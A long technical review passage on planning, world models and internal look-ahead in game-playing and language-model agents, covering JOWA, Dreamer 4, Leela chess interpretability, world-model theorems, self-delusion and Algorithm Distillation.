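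During play, JOWA searches two steps ahead. It considers only the two to four actions with the highest learned values at each position, and rates each pair of actions by

r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · max Q(s₂, a)

The first two terms are the predicted rewards, and the last is the learned value of the best action in the state that follows. With four actions per position, the search makes 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 predictions for each move.

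In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, all the agents learned from the same 10 million transitions per game. The scores are human-normalised interquartile means:

| Agent | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JOWA with planning | 150 million | 78.9% |
| JOWA without planning | 150 million | 50.8% |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | 200 million | 50.2% |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 200 million | 49.8% |
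| Scaled Q-learning | 80 million | 42.0% |
| Cloning | 120 million | 32.9% |

Without planning, JOWA does about as well as the two return-conditioned agents, so its entire lead over them comes from planning. Planning raised the score of JOWA's 40-million-parameter version from 27.1% to 37.1%, but that of the 70-million-parameter version only from 45.1% to 47.6%. JOWA's lead is smaller in the median game, where it scored 45.6% with planning, compared with 40.0% for Elastic Decision Transformer and 39.1% for Multi-Game Decision Transformer.

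The cloning agent is almost the same transformer as JOWA without the world model and the learned values. Those two additions together raised the score by 18 points before any planning. To separate them, Cheng and colleagues trained 40-million-parameter versions on six games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 112.3% |
| No training to predict the game | 65.9% |
| No pessimism about unseen actions | 63.7% |
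| Shared transformer learns only from predicting the game | 30.7% |

The second row probably overstates how much world modelling helps value learning, because an agent that can't predict the game can't plan either. The last row shows that the shared transformer also needs to learn from the values, since a network trained only to predict screens and rewards was a poor basis for choosing actions.

Cheng and colleagues compared their planner, a two-step search, with Monte Carlo tree search in seven games where JOWA played badly without planning. The average score was −2% without planning, 22% with tree search and 38% with the two-step search. The two-step search slowed JOWA from 10.8 frames per second to 1.26, and tree search slowed it to 0.12. Cheng and colleagues say tree search was very sensitive to its settings and too slow to tune easily, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is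 better. The result fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that a short search can be enough.

JOWA also adapted better to new games. Cheng and colleagues trained the agents further on 5,000 transitions of skilled play, or about four episodes, from each of five games left out of the original training. JOWA reached 65% of the DQN agent's score, and the two return-conditioned agents each reached 38%. A JOWA network without the earlier training on 15 games reached 18%, so most of JOWA's performance in the new games came from that training.

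These results have caveats because Cheng and colleagues built or adapted the competing agents themselves, turned sticky actions off during testing and ran only 16 episodes per game.

Cheng and colleagues also tried imagination training, in which half of the training data consisted partly of imagined play. With this training, the score of a 40-million-parameter JOWA on the six games fell from 112.3% to 46.4%. They suspect that prediction errors built up over the imagined steps and that their method was too pessimistic about imagined actions. They did not look for a better version because the run took 31 days.

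### Dreamer 4: practising Minecraft inside a world model

Dreamer 4 uses imagination training successfully in a much longer game, Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of play by the people OpenAI had hired for VPT (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It became the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

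Training has three stages:

1. **World model.** A transformer learns to predict each frame of the recordings from earlier frames and actions. It starts from random noise and refines the frame in four rounds.
2. **Cloning.** The researchers add outputs for actions and rewards, and train them on the recordings with a label for the current task, such as mining iron ore.
3. **Imagination training.** Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses actions and the world model generates what happens next. The policy becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the learned value predicted, and less likely to repeat those that turned out worse. A penalty keeps it close to the cloned policy.

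In the third stage, training changes only the policy and the value estimate. During play, Dreamer 4 chooses its actions without running the world model forward to compare possible futures.

Dreamer 4 has to learn how to complete each task on the way to a diamond, but the order of the tasks comes from a fixed list that the researchers wrote. The list runs from collecting ten logs and making planks, through the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, to mining diamonds. Imagination training does not teach the agent the whole route. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 333 actions away, or about 17 seconds, counts for only 37% of its full value.

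Hafner and colleagues compared five agents over 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a random world:

| Item | VPT | Cloning | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 65.3% | 95.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 52.6% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
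| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 6.9% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 0% | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

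VPT here is the cloned version after further training on early-game video but before any reinforcement learning. Gemma 3 is a Google text-and-image model that the researchers trained further to copy the recorded actions. The last two columns show the same agent before and after imagination training.

A cloning agent trained without imagination closes most of the gap between VPT and Dreamer 4. VPT received no task labels, so the fairest comparison is with a version of the cloning agent that also had none. That version made a crafting table in 63.8% of episodes and a stone pickaxe in 8.8%, far ahead of VPT. It learned from the players' real actions, while VPT learned from actions inferred from web video. Adding task labels raised the stone pickaxe rate to 53.8%.

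Starting from the world model raised the score again, to 89.4%. This agent also copies actions and does not look ahead, so learning to predict the game seems to help a network play it, as in RoboCat and JAT. But part of the gain may come from extra data, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the ordinary cloning agent learned only from the parts most relevant to the tasks.

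Imagination training made almost no difference for items up to the stone pickaxe, which the agent could already make reliably. It helped more with harder items, raising the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cutting the average time to make one in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes (0.7%), and the same agent before imagination training found none. If the two were equally good, Dreamer 4 would have a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven diamonds, so the improvement is probably real, but the agent is still very unreliable. After practice in the real game, VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes that lasted only ten minutes. That practice took about 194,000 hours of game time, which would be impossible for a physical robot.

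Hafner and colleagues also state that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. They compare Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours with the 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI collected. Baker and colleagues trained VPT on the 70,000 hours that remained after cleaning, so the difference is closer to 28 times.

The quality of the world model probably explains why imagination training worked here. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the simulated game, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier one. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, which is a problem because collecting items is central to the game.

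The model also needs few recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions got 85% to 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure. In principle, a world model could therefore learn from web video without first labelling every frame with an action, which VPT had to do.

### How large the gap is, and why scores don't line up

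The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same agent with and without foresight. Tree search during play raised MuZero Unplugged's score by about a third. Two-step planning raised JOWA's score by more than half with the largest network and by about 5% with the middle-sized one. Imagination training raised Dreamer 4's success rate for iron pickaxes by about 70% but left its rate for stone pickaxes almost unchanged.

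The gap is small when the task is short and the recordings contain good examples of all of it, as with the walking robots. It is largest in mazes that require stitching and in the later stages of Minecraft, where few recorded players got far or the agent has to complete many steps in a row. Even there, learned values often contribute more than the search.

Scores from different papers can't simply be ranked, because a percentage depends on what counts as 100%. These are two of MuZero Unplugged's scores from the full recordings, on both common scales:

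| Game | Points | DQN agent = 100% | Human = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 582 | 371% | 2,019% |
| Seaquest | 8,412 | 264% | 20% |

The same play in Seaquest rates as excellent on one scale and poor on the other, so comparing MuZero Unplugged's median of 265% with JOWA's 78.9% doesn't show which agent plays better. The two figures also cover different games, use different averages and come from different amounts of data.

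The same method can get very different scores in different studies. Multi-Game Decision Transformer reached 126% of human level in its original study but only 49.8% in the one by Cheng and colleagues, which used fewer games and less data. When both agents learned from the same recordings, JOWA scored higher, at 78.9%. Comparing that score with the 126% would instead suggest that planning makes an agent worse.

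## Whether networks without search look ahead internally

Decision Transformer and Gato have no search procedure, but a network could still work out future moves in its layers. This is worth checking because Gato plays Sokoban fairly well, and one wrong push in Sokoban can ruin a puzzle. The best evidence of internal look-ahead comes from a chess network that learned from the results of tree search. In small Decision Transformers, researchers have so far found learned reactions and a memory of earlier observations.

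### Three explanations for good play

A network may have **learned reactions**, which link features of the current situation directly to an action, such as turning when an obstacle is ahead. It may form an **internal estimate** of how well things are going or how well each action will turn out, without representing the moves in between. The Decision Transformer variant that also predicts its return makes such an estimate. A network with **internal look-ahead** represents particular future moves and uses them to choose the current one.

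In the treasure hunt, a reaction, an estimate, or look-ahead could each make an agent turn left at the gate. A reaction would link the gate to a left turn, and an estimate would put left at 10 points and right at 3. With look-ahead, the network's activity at the gate would already represent going south at the bridge, and disturbing that representation would change the turn at the gate.

The explanations make different predictions about difficult positions:

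| Explanation | New position | Win that needs a long exact sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reactions | Good play if familiar features still call for the same action | Failure if the first move looks bad |
| Internal estimate | Good play if similar positions have similar values | Possibly a good first move, but mistakes where one detail decides the outcome |
| Internal look-ahead | Good play if the network predicts the consequences correctly | Success up to the depth that its layers can handle |

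Since behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right, researchers also examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. A researcher can test whether an agent's network represents that the agent is holding a key by training a probe on activations from positions where it does and does not have the key, then testing the probe on new positions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a probe can score well by using superficial cues or can find information that the network never uses. Training the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself.

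In an intervention, researchers switch off one part of the network, or copy in activations from a different position, and see whether the play changes. If replacing the "key" activations stops the agent from heading for the door, its play depends on them. Almost any large disturbance can harm play, so a good experiment compares this effect with that of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

### Decision Transformers in grid worlds

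In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom (2023) trained a one-layer Decision Transformer on a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal square without hitting walls or randomly moving obstacles. The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for a collision. The network receives only the current view and the target return. With a target of 0.9, it heads for the goal and avoids obstacles, but with a target of −1, it avoids the goal and not the obstacles.

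Bloom traced these behaviours to individual parts of the network. Switching off one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, made the agent hit obstacles when the target return was 0.9. Switching off the other head made it enter the goal from above when the target return was −1. The network had apparently learned to react to the target return together with whatever is directly ahead.

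Some of the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The input gives each object a type number and a colour number. For the square ahead, the network adds 0.27 × type − 0.742 × colour to its preference for moving forward over turning right:

| Square ahead | Type | Colour | Contribution to moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
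| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the network strongly discourages walking into walls but hardly responds to obstacles, which the attention head handles. Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. The network also had little opportunity to look ahead, because it had only one layer and no memory, and the obstacles moved at random.

Bloom's next network, MemoryDT, has three layers and takes up to nine steps as input. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, the agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. It nearly always follows the same routine, and its only real decision is whether to turn left or right.

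In one of the four layouts, MemoryDT has no clear preference at that point. If it always takes its most likely action, it turns around, looks at the first object again and then goes to the correct one. This resembles deliberate information gathering, but the network may have copied it from the recorded agent. With a target of 0 in the same layout, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it already had enough information to tell the two apart.

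*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* describes a pattern in the network's internal representation of the scene that distinguishes keys from balls, wherever they appear. When the first object was a key, adding two balls elsewhere in that observation shifted the later choice between left and right, as did adding two keys when the first object was a ball. These shifts were mostly 80% to 90% as large as the shift from swapping the first object itself. Changing the pattern directly also reversed the choice in most layouts. These results show that a remembered observation controls a later action, but they don't test whether the network represents future moves.

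### Othello-GPT and the current board

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on records of Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave it only lists of moves, without the rules or the layout of the board. They could still use probes to read the contents of the board from its activations. When they changed those activations, the predicted moves changed as if the board itself had changed.

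The network had learned to keep track of the game, but not to play it well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explain in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the recorded moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so training did not favor winning moves. The network's ability to represent the current board also differs from a world model in reinforcement learning, which predicts the result of a chosen action.

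The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

A network with a good internal description of a problem can be very effective with simple reactions. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. The network organises its information by rows, columns and boxes, the units that the rules apply to. Individual neurons then detect when only one digit is possible in a cell and raise that digit's probability, a step that requires no look-ahead.

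The three explanations don't cover every possibility. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer that learned planning tasks from examples of correct actions. The transformer relied on intermediate results stored with its memories of earlier steps, a method that matched neither standard value learning nor standard planning with a world model.

### A chess network trained on Stockfish's judgements

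In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer can play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds searching each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. During play, the program uses the network to estimate how well each legal move will turn out and chooses the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't generate the positions that would follow.

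On the website Lichess, the agent reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was 2299. Here are the results from a tournament between programs and from 10,000 puzzles, which count as solved only if every move is correct:

| Agent | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
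| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers. But it is rated 412 points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Search also adds 566 rating points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's.

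The agent's failures are consistent with a network that estimates the value of moves without planning ahead. In a clearly won position, many moves get nearly the same top rating, so the agent can start one winning sequence and switch to another on the next move. A smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. The training labels are partly responsible, because they give every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning regardless of its length. Even a network that looked ahead perfectly could learn the same behavior from them.

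Ruoss and colleagues worked around this problem with Stockfish. If the agent's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. The agent therefore had occasional help from a search engine in its Lichess games, though only in positions that were already won. It also can't detect draws by repetition on its own, because its input leaves out the earlier positions. A chess master who reviewed its games found occasional tactical mistakes.

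The network may still look ahead internally. With the same number of parameters, an 8-layer version solved 79.5% of a smaller set of puzzles, while a 2-layer version solved 54.7%. More layers allow more steps of calculation, but the result doesn't show that those steps represent chess moves.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such moves directly. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which rates moves in a single pass when used without the engine's search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

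"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles and keeps about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though the rook won't move there until White's next turn.

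The researchers tested this in three ways:

1. **Copying activations.** They made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed board into the original run. Doing this for the square of the player's next move, such as h4, had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the squares unrelated to the change or the current move, the equivalent drop was to 37%.
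2. **Cutting a connection.** One attention head often carries information from the square of the player's next move back to the square of the current one. Removing that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
3. **Reading out the next move.** A probe identified the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

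These results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

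The experiments also followed only one line of play per puzzle, while planning requires comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela processes information about more than one line and about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. This look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

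### When Leela drops the right move

A network that looks ahead internally may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the network's final output was a different move.

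The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and Leela usually played a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its activations to weaken this preference for safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of them.

Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move Leela chose. All three explanations therefore seem to apply to the same network. Leela appears to have found the correct move by looking ahead and rated it higher, but played another because of a learned preference for safe moves.

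Something similar may happen in language models trained on written plans. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that these models plan worse on unfamiliar problems even when their internal representations are robust to small changes.

### Why chess is a favourable case

Both chess networks learned from data shaped by search. The transformer by Ruoss and colleagues learned from labels that Stockfish produced by searching. The Leela network learned from an earlier network's tree searches, with targets based on how often the search tried each move. To match such labels or targets, a network has to predict what a search would find, and internal look-ahead is one way to do that.

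Agents that copy human or machine play usually get much less information. VPT's training data contain the action a player took, but not the alternatives the player considered. Gato also copied only its experts' actions, even when those experts had been trained with look-ahead. The chess results show that a transformer can learn look-ahead from a fixed dataset, but they don't show that Gato or VPT did.

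However, a network may not need search results in its training data to learn to look ahead. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied developed internal planning without them, although, unlike Gato, it learned by playing the game itself.

### What a general agent must have learned

A mathematical result approaches the question without examining activations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an approximate world model, and that its choices are enough to recover it. The theorem assumes that:

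- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other
- the agent observes the full state and doesn't choose at random
- for every goal with up to n parts, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the permitted failure rate

A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the key, then the door", or a choice between sequences. Let p be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and p̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees

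|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and at most about 0.06 when n = 201. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must first step left or right, then press the button ten times. Stepping left wins the bet if the door opens at most k times, and stepping right wins if it opens more often. For k = 6, right wins 65% of the time. For k = 7, left wins 62% of the time. A capable agent therefore switches from right to left at k = 7, so an observer can infer from the switch that the door opens about seven times in ten.

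The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. If one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 80%, such an agent chooses the first. It would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can pursue such goals perfectly without a world model.

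They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state. It also narrows the range of goals an agent must achieve for the theorem to apply.

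In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a common type of agent that chooses actions from the current state and the goal, without memory. They prove that no imperfect agent of this type can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on all goals as the goals get longer. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure needs each transition's true probability for comparison, so it can confirm what an agent has learned but can't discover the rules of an unknown environment.

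### Whether Decision Transformer or Gato qualifies

Decision Transformer doesn't meet the theorem's main condition. The only goal a user can give it is a target return, such as 20 points, so a user can't ask it to visit one place and then another. Its score followed the target closely in Pong, but target scores cover a much narrower range of goals than the theorem requires. In many games, the score also reveals little about most of the transitions.

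Gato comes closer because it performs hundreds of tasks, some with written instructions. But its prompt mainly identifies a task it has already learned, and its published scores are relative to the experts it copied, not to the best possible agent. A high average on a fixed list of tasks doesn't show that it could handle new combinations of goals. Gato also chooses its actions partly at random and often sees only part of the state, but the extension by Cifuentes allows for both.

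The theorem therefore doesn't show whether either agent contains a world model. An agent can learn how a game works and still fail at many goals, so such failures don't rule one out. Richens and colleagues stress that even when an agent meets its conditions, the theorem proves only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Testing whether it does would still require interventions like those on Leela.

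## What the results show about language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks. Much like Gato or VPT, it is first trained to predict recorded tokens. But current agents also learn to predict text about outcomes, receive rewards for completing tasks and can write down their reasoning before they act. They therefore share only some of the weaknesses of game-playing agents.

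### Where the likeness is close

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out that text on the web consists of actions, mostly by people, because someone chose each word. Learning to predict those words is behaviour cloning of the writers, both good and bad.

The likeness is even closer when developers train the model further on recorded tool use. The parts of such a recording match those of a recorded game:

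| Recorded game | Recorded tool use |
|---|---|
| Picture on the screen | Contents of a file, search results, an error message |
| Button press | Command, mouse click or search query |
| Episode | One attempt at a task |

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that ByteDance's Seed team trained on recordings of both games and other computer tasks. The team started with a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images. They trained it on more than 20,000 hours of games, then added recordings of programming, desktop software use and online research. For all of these recordings, the network learned to predict each action from everything that came before it.

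In Game-TARS's recordings, more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one, so a network can predict most of them without using the picture, like the driver in the brake-light example. OpenAI's team had handled a similar problem in VPT by removing idle frames, but the ByteDance team objects that waiting is sometimes the right move. It kept all the frames and reduced the weight of repeated actions in the loss. The first press of a key counts fully, the second in a row counts half, the third a quarter, and so on.

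| Training loss | All actions predicted correctly | Changed actions predicted correctly | Success in Minecraft combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 59% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Lower weights for repeats | 47% | 39% | 22.2% |

The agent that predicted the recorded play less accurately was better at playing. A language-model agent's accuracy at predicting recorded tool use could also be a misleading measure of its performance if most steps are routine.

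### Outcomes, rewards and written reasoning

Gato didn't learn to predict the results of its actions, but ordinary text often describes both an action and its result. To predict the end of "I deleted the configuration file, and then the server", a language model has to learn something about servers. It can therefore serve as a rough world model in words, although its predictions may be wrong and it may not use them when choosing an action.

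Many current agents also train by reinforcement learning on task success. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team used this method for the agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), which is built on the language model Gemini. Each training task gives the agent a starting point in a game and an instruction, and the agent receives a reward if a program confirms that it has carried out the instruction. VPT also improved greatly with reinforcement learning, which Decision Transformer and Gato did not use.

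The third difference is that a language model can write before it acts. This writing is planning in the narrow sense only if it compares what different actions would lead to, so a list of steps copied from a familiar recipe doesn't count.

The ByteDance team tested how much written reasoning helps. One version of Game-TARS never wrote any, one wrote at every step, and one learned to write only at important moments:

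| Reasoning | Minecraft success | Doom score | Time in a race | Points in 2048 | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| Every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| Important moments | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

Reasoning doubled the score in the number puzzle 2048, where one careless move can ruin the board, but in Doom the agent did best without reasoning. Constant reasoning also caused a new kind of error, in which the agent stopped too early after writing that it had reached a goal when it had not.

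### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

That error resembles a problem that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the task it faces. They illustrate it with two equally common tasks, each involving two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in box 1 in the first task and in box 2 in the second.

The recordings come from an expert who knows where the prize is, but they don't include that knowledge. They show only that the player opened box 1 or box 2 and found a prize. A network trained on them learns that players open each box half the time and always win.

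These predictions are correct for the expert. By Bayes' rule, if the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there is

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

When the network plays without information about where the prize is, it opens box 1 with a probability of 50%. Once "opened box 1" is in its context, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every recorded player who opened box 1 knew the prize was there and found it. The network's choice was a guess, so the true probability is still 50%.

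Over many steps, this mistake can make an agent stick with a bad choice. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an agent copying this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It could update its belief in two ways:

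| Probability that arm 3 is the best | Own choice counts as evidence | Only the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After pulling arm 3 and winning nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the first case, losing makes the agent more confident in arm 3. An expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any particular other arm, and this outweighs the evidence from one loss. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the agent that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice. In one run it pulled the same bad arm 19 times. The agent that learned only from results ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three.

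More recordings don't help with this problem, because every recorded expert already knew which task it was performing. A larger network doesn't help either, because the original network already predicts the expert perfectly. The problem is small when the observations reveal the task, as an Atari screen usually does. When they don't, a demonstration of the task can help, and Gato's prompts included one.

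Ortega and colleagues add that asking for a high return can cause the same error, because the request is also a choice made without knowing the hidden facts. In the gambling game, asking for 1 point doesn't make the gamble more likely to win.

For a language-model agent, the hidden fact might be something a recorded programmer knew. A programmer who writes "the bug is in the date function" has usually found evidence for it, perhaps in a conversation that the recording leaves out. A model can generate the same sentence as a guess and, once the sentence is in its context, continue as if it were established. If developers train the next model on such output, that model learns the same mistakes.

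### What feedback on its own play changes

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the agent chooses an action, the game responds, and an expert who knows the hidden fact reports what the right action would have been. The loss depends on the expert's answer, but the agent's own choice stays in the context. In the two-box game, the agent's guesses now lead to a frog half the time, so it learns that its choice is not evidence of where the prize is. If it gets a second try after finding a frog, it also learns from the expert's answer to open the other box.

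Asking an expert for corrections is an older idea, and *Apprentice* also used it, with scripted teachers. Corrections usually serve to stop small copying errors from adding up, which matters less as the copy improves. But when some information is hidden, even a perfect copy of the expert needs corrections.

Rewards from the agent's own play can have a similar effect without an expert. Suppose choosing the prize earns 1 point, choosing the frog loses 1 point, and lifting a lid to look first loses 0.1 points. The expert already knows where the prize is, so it never looks. An agent that copies the expert doesn't look either and averages 0 points. An agent that practises for reward can discover that looking first earns 0.9 points every time. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an agent to gather information that the recorded players didn't need.

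Fixed recordings don't allow this kind of correction. If the agent opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the expert opened box 2 first may come from the other task. Ortega and colleagues say that learning to adapt from such demonstrations alone is an open problem. They consider recordings of experts, not of players who are still learning.

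### Algorithm Distillation: copying a learner

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on whole learning histories. Each history follows an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent from its first clumsy episodes to skilled play on one task. The training loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, but the episodes stay in order and the context window covers several of them.

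Suppose a learner is searching a dark room for an invisible goal. In early episodes it wanders, and after finding the goal it walks there more and more directly. To predict the learner's next move, the network has to infer from earlier episodes where the rewards came from and how the learner will use that information. After training, the network's weights stay fixed. It enters a new room with an empty context, explores, and improves as the context fills with its own attempts.

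Training on the recorded play of an agent that was still learning largely avoids self-delusion. That agent had to discover the goal from rewards, so its actions depended only on knowledge that the network can also acquire from rewards, as long as the network's context window reaches back far enough.

Laskin and colleagues argue that Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato can't improve through trial and error because their training data show no learning or their windows are too short to contain it. Their own tests covered five kinds of task:

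- a slot machine with ten arms, where the good arms were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in the test
- a dark room of 9 × 9 squares with an invisible goal
- a larger dark room of 17 × 17 squares, with a single reward per episode
- a dark room with an invisible key and door, which has 6,561 possible layouts, fewer than 2,000 of them in training
- a 3D maze with a hidden platform, where the agent receives only images

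The agent trained on learning histories learned from its own attempts in every task. In the dark rooms it matched a method that had practised for a billion steps during training, and in the 3D maze it came within 13% of that method. Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer on expert play alone, which makes it similar to Gato, but this version failed to explore or improve on most tasks. When they filled the context with mediocre play, the expert-trained version stayed near that level, while the agent trained on learning histories improved to nearly optimal play.

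The agent can learn faster than the learner it copied. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of some histories, so each recorded episode showed the learner after ten more episodes of practice. The agent learned to improve at this faster rate. The original learners still reached slightly higher final scores, but each mastered only one task.

The main obstacle is the length of the context window. The agent needed two to four episodes of history to learn well, which is at most 200 steps in the small grid worlds. In Minecraft, four ten-minute episodes at 20 actions per second would take 48,000 steps.

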